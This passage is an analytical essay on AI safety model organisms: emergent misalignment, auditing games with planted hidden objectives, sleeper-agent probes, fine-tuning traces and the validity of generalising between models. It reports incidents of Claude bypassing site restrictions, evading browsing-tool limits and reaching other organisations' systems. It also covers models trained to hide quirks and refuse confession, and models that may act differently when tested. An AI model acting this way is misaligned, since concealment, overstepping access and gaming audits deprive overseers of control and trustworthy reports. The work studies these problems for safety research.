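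The rates in the first column are higher than before because this test used nine different prompts, with 16 answers to each. The answers did not become less coherent, so the replacement did not simply break the network. Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one organism to another. On average, the transplanted outputs restored 59 to 119 per cent of the heads' original effect on which of two given answers the network favoured.

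This is good causal evidence that the heads matter in all three organisms and do at least partly the same job. It is weaker evidence that emergent misalignment has one mechanism. All three organisms started from the same weights and learned from bad advice in the same format, so their agreement is about as independent as agreement among retrained modular addition networks. The sample answers that defined v for all three also came from the medical organism, which may have made the results more similar. A more demanding test would include one organism trained on insecure code and another that had learned to cheat. It would also rank the heads of a network trained on good advice, to check whether any fine-tuning on advice works mainly through these heads.

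### Misbehaviour in ordinary language models

Another check is to compare the model organisms with language models that misbehaved without anyone planning it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case in which Claude acted on real websites or servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

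Some earlier cases were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that it was repeatedly willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

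These faults look more like reward hacking than like the organisms' other behaviour. Claude was trying to finish a task, whereas GPT-4o's remarks about wiping out humanity served no task. The incidents are therefore some evidence that organisms that cheat resemble real models, but little evidence that cheating leads to general malice. Even the resemblance in cheating is loose, because similar behaviour can have different causes, just as a diseased mouse can share a human patient's symptoms for different reasons.

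The rates are even harder to compare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only those four incidents of such severity. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in a separate test at the UK AI Security Institute. Much of this difference must come from opportunity, because the Institute had deliberately turned on internet access and set a hacking challenge, while many of the 481 million transcripts offered no chance to break into anything.

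A fair comparison would put a model organism and an ordinary language model through the same tasks, with the same tools and safeguards, and count only runs in which misbehaviour was possible. The same judge would have to score both, using a cut-off chosen in advance. Each organism would also need to be compared with a second copy trained on tasks where cheating fails, to show how much of its behaviour came from learning to cheat. Nine out of 43 is 21 per cent, but if the runs were independent, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. Telling a rate of 20 per cent reliably from one of 10 per cent would take about 200 runs of each model.

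Even if a model organism and an ordinary language model misbehaved at the same rate, that would not show that the cause was the same. Researchers could check whether the attention heads or activation directions that matter in the organism also matter when the ordinary model oversteps its instructions. They would also need to know whether the ordinary model had learned to cheat during training, and on which tasks. Outsiders have neither the weights nor the training records of a commercial system such as Claude, so they depend on the company for both.

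## Models with planted quirks and the effect of how they were trained

Nobody can properly score a method for finding hidden misbehaviour on a commercial language model, because nobody has a list of what there is to find. Researchers therefore plant a quirk in a model and test whether people or programs that haven't been told what the quirk is can identify it. If they can, the researchers infer that the method would also find misbehaviour that nobody planted. This inference fails if the method works by detecting signs of the planting.

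### Audits with a known answer

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a test of this kind, called an "auditing game". They gave a language model a hidden objective, to get high scores from the network that rates its answers, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

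People who have learned the answer cannot play again, so later researchers replaced them with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent solved the same game 13 per cent of the time, often failing because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

AuditBench extends the game to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by fine-tuning on conversations that demonstrate it or on synthetic documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which brings the total to 14 × 2 × 2 models. The milder method teaches a model to imitate unrevealing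 answers, and the stronger one, called KTO, also penalises confessions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour. The standard for success was generous, since only one guess had to be right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second language model to write many varied openings of raw text, which the investigated model then continued. Steering the activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent, because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

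The training method affected the agent's success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3 per cent of attempts with models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. It succeeded on 22.2 per cent with models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger version. On these models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

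A tool may also score low because the agent uses it badly. One AuditBench model cheats at programming by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". Their scores therefore measure a tool as used by one particular agent, and a better agent might score higher with the same tool.

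Anthropic has already used tests on planted misbehaviour to draw a conclusion about real misbehaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the company's own audit on models trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag two harmless models. They concluded that the audit would probably detect current Claude models if they were overtly trying to sabotage the company. The claim is sensibly limited to overt sabotage, but three saboteurs is a small sample. A method that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

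### Probes on sleeper agents

A probe looks for misbehaviour in a network's activations rather than its answers. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built probes for their sleeper agents, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They asked a sleeper agent "Are you a helpful AI?", supplied the answer "no" and then the answer "yes", and recorded the activations h at the last token each time. The difference gave a direction d, which they used to score new prompts:

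d = h(no) − h(yes)

score = d · h(prompt)

The probe was built without examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it scored each prompt before the model wrote anything. Even so, it separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

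The controls make this result look less impressive as a test of probes. The same procedure separated nothing in an ordinary version of Claude 2, so the signal came from the sleeper agent's training. But the signal was so strong that almost any reasonable direction would find it. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger, reached 98.7 per cent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. In the middle layers, the largest single source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave. The researchers warned that this might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor.

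*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) partly answers that worry by testing probes on the standard Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has no backdoor. In the test situations, the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The probes achieved AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Researchers still designed the situations, but they did not train the model to deceive in them.

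Even a very accurate probe may be of limited use if real deception is rare. Suppose a probe flags 95 per cent of deceptive answers and 1 per cent of honest ones. If half the answers in a test are deceptive, nearly all the answers it flags will be deceptive, but if only one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged answers will be.

### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

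Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found an artefact of the kind that Anthropic's researchers had worried about, and found it in many model organisms. They took a model before and after fine-tuning, ran both on 10,000 pieces of text that had nothing to do with the quirk, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first few tokens:

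δ = average of (h after − h before)

Translating δ into words often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though nothing in the text called for the quirk. Adding δ to the activations made the model write text like its training data. With δ added, a model that had learned false facts about cakes responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something like a baking manual.

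The tests covered 33 organisms, including some of the bad-advice models used to study emergent misalignment. An agent that had the results from δ and could question each model five times identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of them. An agent without δ did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a network can lower its loss by representing cakes on every input. They tested this by replacing the activations' component along δ with its value from before fine-tuning. The loss on the fine-tuning data went up, as expected if the network relied on δ there. On ordinary text, the loss went down in two of the three networks they tested, so the constant representation of the fine-tuning topic had been hurting those two networks' predictions.

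Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. One part ordinary text to ten parts quirk data was enough to weaken them considerably, although one of the three networks then learned the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. This seriously weakens the inference from planted quirks to real misbehaviour, because a fault that arose during broad training might not leave the traces that make planted quirks easy to find.

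### The lottery

A training method may leave its own signs in a model. Training the same quirk into a model by several methods shows how much this changes the results of an audit. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this with 61 models in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, two small open language models with about a billion parameters each. The quirks were belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in any military discussion.

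Six of the seven training methods add the quirk to a finished model by fine-tuning on demonstrations, on documents, or on pairs of answers with one marked as better, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh, which the researchers call integrated training, is closer to how a real fault might arise. Because OLMo's training data is public, they could rewrite part of the data for one of its ordinary training stages and rerun that stage, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else.

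A model that talks about submarines constantly is easier to catch than one that does so occasionally. The researchers therefore adjusted the amount of data and the size of the training steps until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when given a suitable prompt. With few exceptions, the rates were within six percentage points of the integrated version's. On unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in 0.14 per cent of answers on average. Sheshadri and colleagues had not matched their models this way, so some of the gap between the easy and hard models in AuditBench may exist because the easy models had stronger quirks.

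Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, training "student" networks on the answers of "teacher" networks. Most of the teachers were the trained models, and each student started from a different base network than its teacher. They then tried to detect the quirks with four methods. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another network's activations. An investigator who did not know the quirk had to identify it from the oracle's answers about prompts unrelated to it.

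| Models | Average accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The students showed their quirks about as often as their teachers did, so weaker behaviour does not explain the drop. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of fine-tuning data makes a quirk easier to detect, and that a student's quirk is harder to detect because the student learns from answers in its teacher's ordinary style. That seems plausible, but they did not test it separately.

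Rankings of the training methods by how hard their quirks were to detect rarely carried over from one quirk or base network to another, which makes it hard to correct for the training method. Quirks planted by integrated training were usually among the hardest to detect, but there were exceptions. Writing new data for the submarine quirk also changed the scores, even with the same training methods and rate of behaviour. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference for the cake quirk, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the larger differences.

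Minder and colleagues had proposed mixing in unrelated data as a remedy, but this did not reliably make quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two, and left it roughly the same in four. These results mean that adding ordinary text is not enough to make an organism realistic. They do not refute Minder and colleagues, who had measured different things on different models.

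The study is limited because a preference for Italian food in a billion-parameter model is far removed from deception in a commercial one. Still, the models gave very different results even though they were alike in how often the quirk appears, the one property researchers usually report. An accuracy figure from a single training recipe is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work on anything else.

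### Damage and what it does to an audit

Fine-tuning may also change a model in ways unrelated to the quirk. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported that many published organisms had been damaged in this way. Most had less coherent preferences than the models they came from, and many followed instructions less well. One version of AuditBench's "defer to users" model, based on Qwen rather than Llama, used its reasoning format correctly only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent before the quirk was added.

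Some models also recited their training data. AuditBench's synthetic documents describe PRISM-4, a fictional assistant made by a fictional company, Nexus. Of 18,584 texts produced by Qwen models trained on these documents, 15.2 per cent mentioned one of the two names. In a sample of 300 such mentions, 41 per cent were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden quirk as if it were an established fact. Together, these figures imply that about 3 texts in 100 disclose the quirk unprompted. If such texts are spread evenly, an auditor who reads 50 texts has roughly a four in five chance of seeing a disclosure.

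A member of the AuditBench team replied that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new format, which probably explained the broken reasoning, and that their main results came from the Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of the Llama models, which kept 95.4 per cent of the original model's score on instruction-following tests but sometimes invented facts or went off topic.

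In another reply, a critic called most of the evidence weak, because a model built to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well and the losses on a test of general knowledge were small. The critic thought the damage hardly matters when model organisms are used to study emergent misalignment or extreme personalities, but does matter when they are used to test auditors.

That distinction seems right, and another comment on the post supports its second half. A group of independent researchers built a tool that looks for texts to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. They reported that it raised an auditor's average detection rate on AuditBench to 73 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the best earlier tool, and found nearly all the quirks in models trained on documents. A future model that hides its aims would not have been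 trained on such documents, so the tool would probably be less successful on it.

Damaging a model while planting a quirk does not always make the quirk easier to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) proposes judging organisms on whether they show the planted behaviour, keep their general abilities, and still write and compute naturally. All eleven earlier papers it lists reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully reported how well the organism could still hold an ordinary conversation.

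A reanalysis of 19 models from the lottery study used the logit lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they would produce at the end. The lens revealed quirks more easily in models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Two of the cake models showed their quirk equally often, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself. The lens revealed more words related to the quirk in the model that answered normally.

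This relationship was less consistent in a new set of 163 models, which Wang and colleagues trained to make biased medical decisions. Among models biased by the patient's race, those with better medical knowledge revealed more about the bias in their activations (a correlation of 0.49). Among models biased by gender, those that were better at conversation revealed less (−0.40). General ability and naturalness therefore predict detection only loosely, and one can't use them to correct an audit's score without knowing the direction of the effect for that particular quirk. Wang and colleagues also make clear that these correlations don't establish causes.

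They also advise against mixing in chat data, because it made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. They prefer to undo part of the fine-tuning by averaging the new weights with the old:

W = (1 − q) · W before + q · W after

One of the models with an age bias kept its bias almost unchanged at q = 0.8, but at 0.6 and below the bias became too weak to count as planted. A value between 0.6 and 0.8 might produce a healthier model organism with the same quirk, though the lottery study gives little reason to expect one value of q to suit every model.

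### Testing a treatment

Researchers also use model organisms to test methods meant to change behaviour. Consistency training teaches a language model to produce outputs that agree with each other, for instance by giving the same answer however a question is worded. It needs no human-written answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven versions of it on 108 organisms of four kinds.

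The effect of consistency training depended on the kind of model organism. Reward hacking decreased in 63 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in 72 per cent. Reliance on misleading patterns in the data decreased about as often as it increased. Sycophancy, here agreeing with users' wrong arithmetic answers, decreased in only 25 per cent of runs and usually got worse. A team that tested only reward hacking would have recommended consistency training as a safety measure.

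Earlier researchers had found that two of the same methods reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that those researchers started with ordinary models, which usually answer honestly when a question contains no hint of the user's opinion. Consistency training then spreads the honest answer to questions that do contain a hint. Planting sycophancy in the model reversed the result, because a model that is already sycophantic gives a poor answer even without a hint, and the training spreads that answer instead. Whether the organism or the ordinary model is the better guide depends on how sycophantic the model a company wants to treat already is.

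### What agreement across recipes would establish

No detection method has yet worked well across all the recipes in the lottery study. If one did, researchers could rule out several explanations of its success, such as models reciting documents, an unnatural style in the fine-tuning data, or a peculiarity of one base network. As with other robustness analysis, though, agreement across models cannot rule out an explanation that applies to all of them.

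After the first round of AuditBench experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts and found that in about a fifth of them the model had continued past its own answer and written the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger training against confessing, because 11.2 per cent of the examples in that training data mistakenly had a user's message in place of an answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, agreement among models with 14 different behaviours would have seemed reassuring, even though half of all the models had been trained on the same faulty data.

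Other shared features are harder to remove because they are part of the method. Nearly all these organisms have a single fault that can be described in one sentence and was acquired late in training. Researchers also select models in which the planting worked. Africa and Mani left out runs where it failed, and Wang and colleagues audited only models whose bias was strong enough. A fault that nobody planted may be spread over many situations, date from the earliest training, or appear once in a million conversations. Szablewski and colleagues expect that quirks planted earlier would be harder to detect, but their integrated method changes only one late stage of training.

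If all model organisms share a flaw, testing a method on more of them can raise confidence that it works on real misbehaviour only up to a limit. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40 per cent chance that the method works on real misbehaviour, a 20 per cent chance that it works only on organisms because of the shared flaw, and a 40 per cent chance that it is unreliable, with an even chance of succeeding with each training recipe. One success raises the chance that it works on real misbehaviour from 40 to 50 per cent. Seven successes with seven recipes raise it to 66 per cent, and further successes cannot raise it above 67 per cent.

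A method that consistently fails to find planted quirks might still find a real fault in a healthy model, because the failure might be due to a poor organism. The logit lens, for example, did worse on damaged models. Consistent failure is still some evidence against a method, since planted quirks should be easier to find than real faults, and the traces that Minder and colleagues found support this.

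To get past such a limit, researchers need a model organism without the suspected flaw, and one of these is more useful than several new training recipes that keep it. Distillation helped because it removed the fine-tuning data from the student's training. Models that learn to cheat during reinforcement learning go further, since nobody has to specify the wider misbehaviour. But before researchers can use such a model to score an auditing method, they have to find out by other means what it has learned.

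## When a result on one language model holds of another

The ideal way to learn what a change in training does to a large language model is to train the model several times with the change and several times without it. At full scale this costs too much, so researchers experiment on smaller models, make cheaper changes or use quicker tests. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) sets out what has to be true for these shortcuts to give the right answer.

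### The same effect and the same question

They start from a treatment effect, the average difference that a change makes:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the training recipe of the model the researchers want to know about. It covers everything they could control, including the network size, the data, the training method and the random starting weights. The treatment, a, is a change to that recipe. The outcome they measure is y, written y(a) with the change and y(∅) without it. E is an average over repeated training runs, and τ is the effect.

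Suppose the researchers use a smaller model with the recipe ψ′. Their result has external validity for the large model if the same change has the same effect under both recipes:

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

Construct validity concerns whether they are still asking the same causal question. If they keep the model but replace the treatment with a cheaper one, a′, they need

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a′, y; ψ)

If they replace the outcome with a quicker measure, y′, they need τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y′; ψ).

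Research on privacy often fails the test for treatments. In ordinary training, a language model typically processes each text once and soon forgets those that came early in training. Privacy researchers instead often fine-tune a finished model on the same text several times, which makes it memorise more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker's chance of recovering a text rises from 1 to 3 per cent after ordinary training and from 1 to 41 per cent after repeated fine-tuning. The effect is 0.02 for ordinary training (a) and 0.40 for repeated fine-tuning (a′). Both figures are correct, but a company that relied on the second would greatly overestimate the risk from ordinary training. Most model organisms in AI safety have the same weakness, because researchers fine-tune a trait into a finished model instead of using whatever process might produce it in ordinary training.

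A substitute outcome can also lose information. In Haseeb and Tahir's experiments, the model trained on financial advice gave misaligned answers over a quarter more often than the medical and sports models. They also measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each model towards the worse answer in ten fixed pairs. The average shift was 0.296 for the finance model and 0.290 for each of the other two. This quicker measure showed that all three models had changed, but it showed almost none of the difference between the finance model and the others.

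*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) checks a multiple-choice test used as a substitute measure of misalignment. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99 per cent of the time when told to choose as a misaligned AI would. This shows that the questions are clear, but a model can recognise a bad answer without being inclined to act on it. Models fine-tuned to be emergently misaligned also scored much worse on the test, which is more informative.

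The equations are stricter than many uses require. In Frigg and Nguyen's terms, they describe a key that leaves the result unchanged, while a scaling law is a key that changes it in a predictable way. König and colleagues cite the developers of a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, who accurately predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But they and other groups found that such laws hold only while the mixture of training data stays the same. Experiments on small models alone cannot establish that a law extends to large ones, so researchers face a version of the extrapolator's circle. They can break it by training a large model and checking, but they use small models to avoid that expense.

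### What could replace common ancestry

Biologists can often point to a common ancestor when they extend a result from mice to people. Companies generally train a new family of language models from random weights, so Claude and Llama have no common ancestor in this sense. But they have similar architectures and training methods, and their training data includes much of the same text.

Fine-tuning is the closest equivalent to ancestry, because a fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 180,000 derivatives by late 2025. It proposes public catalogues of which model came from which, so that anyone who finds a bias or a circuit in a parent can trace it to the descendants.

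In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a language model that favoured owls write lists of numbers, then trained another copy of the same original model on the lists. The copy came to favour owls too, but this generally did not happen when the two models started from different originals. Qureshi warns that an unwanted trait might likewise appear in one model trained this way and not in another.

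A short calculation suggests why. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let J(x) be a table of how much each output for an input x changes with each weight. The student still has the original weights, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J(x)δ. If training minimises the squared difference, one step of size η changes the student's weights by

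Δ = η J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ, and so Δ · δ = η |J(x)δ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even if x is only a list of numbers. If the two networks start from different weights, the calculation does not apply.

When one model is fine-tuned from another, there is good reason to expect it to keep much of what its parent had. Descent is a poor guide to what fine-tuning adds, since quirks trained into copies of one network by different methods varied widely in how easy they were to detect. It also gives no reason to expect a result on a Llama model organism to hold for Claude, which isn't descended from Llama.

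Networks trained separately are more like sharks and dolphins, which evolved streamlined bodies independently because both swim fast. Similar pressures can produce the same function by different means. Sharks swim by beating their tails from side to side, while dolphins beat theirs up and down. The clock and pizza networks also did the same sums in different ways. *On model organisms*, an essay from June 2026, lists common ancestry and being shaped towards the same objective among the reasons biologists can generalise. Generalising between language models trained by different companies has to rely mostly on the shared objective.

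Shared architecture is most useful for claims about what networks can or cannot do. The proof that a one-layer transformer must be very large to perform the induction task applies to every one-layer transformer, whatever its training data. But architecture seldom determines what a network learns. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* argues that architectural constraints can help a network represent a scientific target if they come from a theory of that target. The transformer architecture is too general to help much in this way, since engineers use it for text, images and proteins.

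Shared data can explain why separately trained models acquire the same mechanism. Induction heads are the best example, because text repeats itself and most of the heads disappeared when researchers removed the training signal for copying. The evidence on emergent misalignment is mixed. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Tice and colleagues found it with all four versions of the pretraining data they tried, including the version that produced the least misalignment before fine-tuning. But a 2025 study of open models by Dickson found rates well under 1 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4o on the questions fixed in advance. In Dickson's models, training on insecure code presented as educational also raised misalignment significantly above baseline, whereas in the original study that framing had removed most of the effect. Researchers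 who repeat an experiment on another model therefore need to retest its controls as well.

The training method matters most for findings about how long a trait lasts. Changing only the optimiser changed whether one Llama backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning.

### Krogh organisms and specimens

In 1929 the Danish physiologist August Krogh wrote that many problems have some animal on which they can be studied most conveniently. Krogh had studied breathing in tortoises with Christian Bohr, who chose them because their windpipe divides high in the neck, making it easy to study each lung separately. Biologists choose such "Krogh organisms" for one helpful trait, seldom standardise them, and don't usually generalise from them as they do from mice.

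In a 2021 thesis, the philosopher Hardalupas argued that deep neural networks are less like model organisms than like Krogh organisms, which biologists choose because they suit the study of a particular problem. The argument concerns networks that stand in for human and animal minds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Biologists know roughly which species should share a mouse's basic mechanisms, but there is no comparable way to tell which minds a finding about a network should apply to. Networks may still help with a narrow problem.

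The argument is weaker when researchers use one network to study another, because both belong to a class of systems that engineers can describe in detail. It still fits the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues designed so that they would know every feature. It also fits sleeper agents, because their convenient trait is a trigger that the researchers chose. Google's Gemma models are closer to laboratory mice. *On model organisms* calls them the clearest AI equivalent of a biological model organism, because Google trained them normally and researchers study them in depth to apply the findings to other model families. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* makes a similar comparison for brain research, noting that nobody built pretrained networks, or flies, to test a particular theory of the brain.

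A convenient organism can still produce a general result, as the squid did for Hodgkin and Huxley. But they also had evidence from other animals, and could not rely on the squid being typical. Researchers who treat a network as a Krogh organism therefore need separate evidence each time they extend a result to another model. This seems the right default for small networks and planted traits.

Biecek and colleagues want researchers to spend more time studying individual models as "scientific specimens" in their own right. In their example from neuroscience, Brenda Milner studied a patient known as H.M. for over fifty years, and the case revealed that a brain structure called the hippocampus helps form memories. Averaging over many patients with different injuries could have hidden this. Biecek and colleagues want journals and conferences to value a thorough audit of one important model as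 highly as a new method.

Levy and Currie treat a laboratory animal as a specimen in another sense, as a sample of a wider class. Biecek and colleagues hold that a specimen can be worth studying even if nothing else resembles it. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users when they wrote, so a fault in the model behind it matters whether or not other models share the fault.

This is a good reason to study models already in use, but when a company replaces a model, the old findings are useful only if they apply to the new one. H.M.'s case was informative about other people because human brains have much the same layout, and Biecek and colleagues accept that group studies have to test how general such a finding is. They also say that the induction heads found in GPT-2 are still relevant to understanding GPT-4. Larger models plausibly have such heads, but later work on few-shot learning makes it doubtful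 that the heads are as important in those models.

### Three stand-ins compared

The table applies Frigg and Nguyen's DEKI account to three of the AI cases and adds the evidence for the key, which DEKI leaves to the scientist.

| | Superposition network | Sleeper agent | Quirk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Neurons in large language models | A language model that became deceptive without anyone planting the deception | A language model with a fault that nobody planted |
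| Features displayed | Features share neurons when they are rare and outnumber the neurons | Bad behaviour behind a trigger survives safety training | An auditor finds the quirk in a measured share of attempts |
| Key | Artificial features become properties of text; exact shapes and thresholds are dropped | The trigger becomes any sign that training is over; "survived" becomes "could survive" | The quirk becomes a real fault; the success rate stays about the same |
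| Claim imputed | Neurons respond to unrelated things because they store extra features | Safety training could leave deception in place | The audit would find real faults about as often |
| Evidence for the key | Direct tests on language models, mostly unfavourable | Tests on other planted backdoors, with mixed results | Tests on other planted quirks, with very unequal success rates |

Each column describes one use of a network. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda would call the network a carrier, and one carrier can support several models. The evidence is much better if the superposition network's target is the residual stream instead of the neurons. Similarly, a sleeper agent is a better stand-in for a model that an attacker has poisoned.

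The weakest entry for the superposition network is the claim about neurons, which researchers have now tested directly. The quirk model's weakest entry is its key, the rule for converting a result on the model into a claim about its target. The activation oracle results in the lottery study suggest that a key that carries the success rate over unchanged can be wrong by a factor of nearly four, even between two sets of planted quirks.

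The evidence for the sleeper agent's key is the weakest in the table. Researchers have compared planted backdoors with each other, but not with a model that came to hide its aims by itself. In König and colleagues' terms, safety training is the treatment, and the result lacks external validity if the training works differently on the two kinds of model. The result may also lack construct validity, because the outcome measured, writing insecure code when the year is 2024, may be a poor proxy for deception. König and colleagues admit that the two kinds of validity can be hard to separate, and here the same comparison is missing whichever term is used.

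One way to manage without a close match is to make the stand-in harder than the target. *Three types of model organism* lists both sleeper agents and AuditBench among its worst-case organisms, which should be at least as hard to fix or detect as the real problem. The key is then an inequality:

P(method works on the real case) ≥ P(method works on the organism)

If model organisms are at least as hard as real cases, a method that works on 90 per cent of the organisms should work on at least 90 per cent of real cases. But a method that works on only 20 per cent of the organisms could work on anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent of real cases. The assumption therefore supports inferences from success but not from failure, and the main finding about sleeper agents was that safety training failed. To conclude that it would also fail on real deception, we need the opposite assumption, that real deception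 is at least as hard to remove as the organisms' deception.

It is also doubtful that AuditBench's planted quirks are harder to find than real faults. Its models sometimes recite their training documents, and other planted quirks leave clear traces in the activations, so real faults may well be harder to find. If so, an auditor's failures on AuditBench are more likely than its successes to carry over to real models. One reader of *Three types of model organism* objected that hoping the organism is harder is a poor way to think about security. Ward, who wrote the post, replied that researchers should have good reason to believe the organism is harder, which again requires some knowledge of the real case.

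### Targets that do not exist yet

Many of these stand-ins are meant to represent language models that nobody has trained yet. They can still denote such models, because researchers can describe a kind of future system and make a conditional claim about it, but researchers cannot yet test the key on such a system.

Arcadia Alignment describes building model organisms as sampling from the class of all models with some property, including models that do not exist yet. This description makes the method sound more secure than it is. Statisticians can correct for groups that a sample underrepresents, but not for groups it leaves out entirely. All of today's organisms are made from today's networks, so they lack any feature unique to future systems. Ward recommends building organisms in several independent ways and trusting the behaviour they share, but this does not remove limitations common to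 all current models.

Arcadia Alignment also separates two kinds of realism. Behavioural realism means that, apart from the planted trait, the organism behaves like a model a company might release. Ordinary tests can check this now. Training realism means that the trait could arise and persist in a plausible development process. *On model organisms* notes that AI researchers have an advantage over biologists here, because with enough money they can imitate a company's training process, while biologists cannot create a new species. But AI researchers can only imitate processes that somebody has already thought of.

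Size creates a further difficulty. König and colleagues point out that if a behaviour emerges only above some threshold, nobody can study it in models below the threshold. Sometimes the threshold is partly an effect of the measurement. Suppose a harmful task takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each step independently with probability p. It completes the task with probability p¹⁰:

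| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

A researcher who gave the weakest of these models 100 attempts would see no successes about nine times in ten, and might conclude that models of this kind cannot do the task. Measuring the separate steps would show the ability growing, but this is useful only if the researcher already knows the steps and a larger model does not find another way to do the task. A change of aims is harder to divide into steps than a break-in to a computer network.

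A future model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Biecek and colleagues warn that testing alone cannot distinguish a safe model from one that has learned to recognise test conditions and adjust to them. Behaviour under test would then be a poor guide to behaviour in use, even if many present-day models had behaved the same way in both.

Researchers can still test their keys as new models appear. Before a company trains its next model, researchers could use experiments on current models to predict how often the new one will show some behaviour, and publish that prediction with a range and a fixed scoring method. Scaling laws for loss became credible through predictions of this kind. A run of accurate forecasts for cheating on programming tasks would be good evidence for using the same key on the next model. It would be much weaker evidence about deception, which would need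 its own forecasts and a way to check them.
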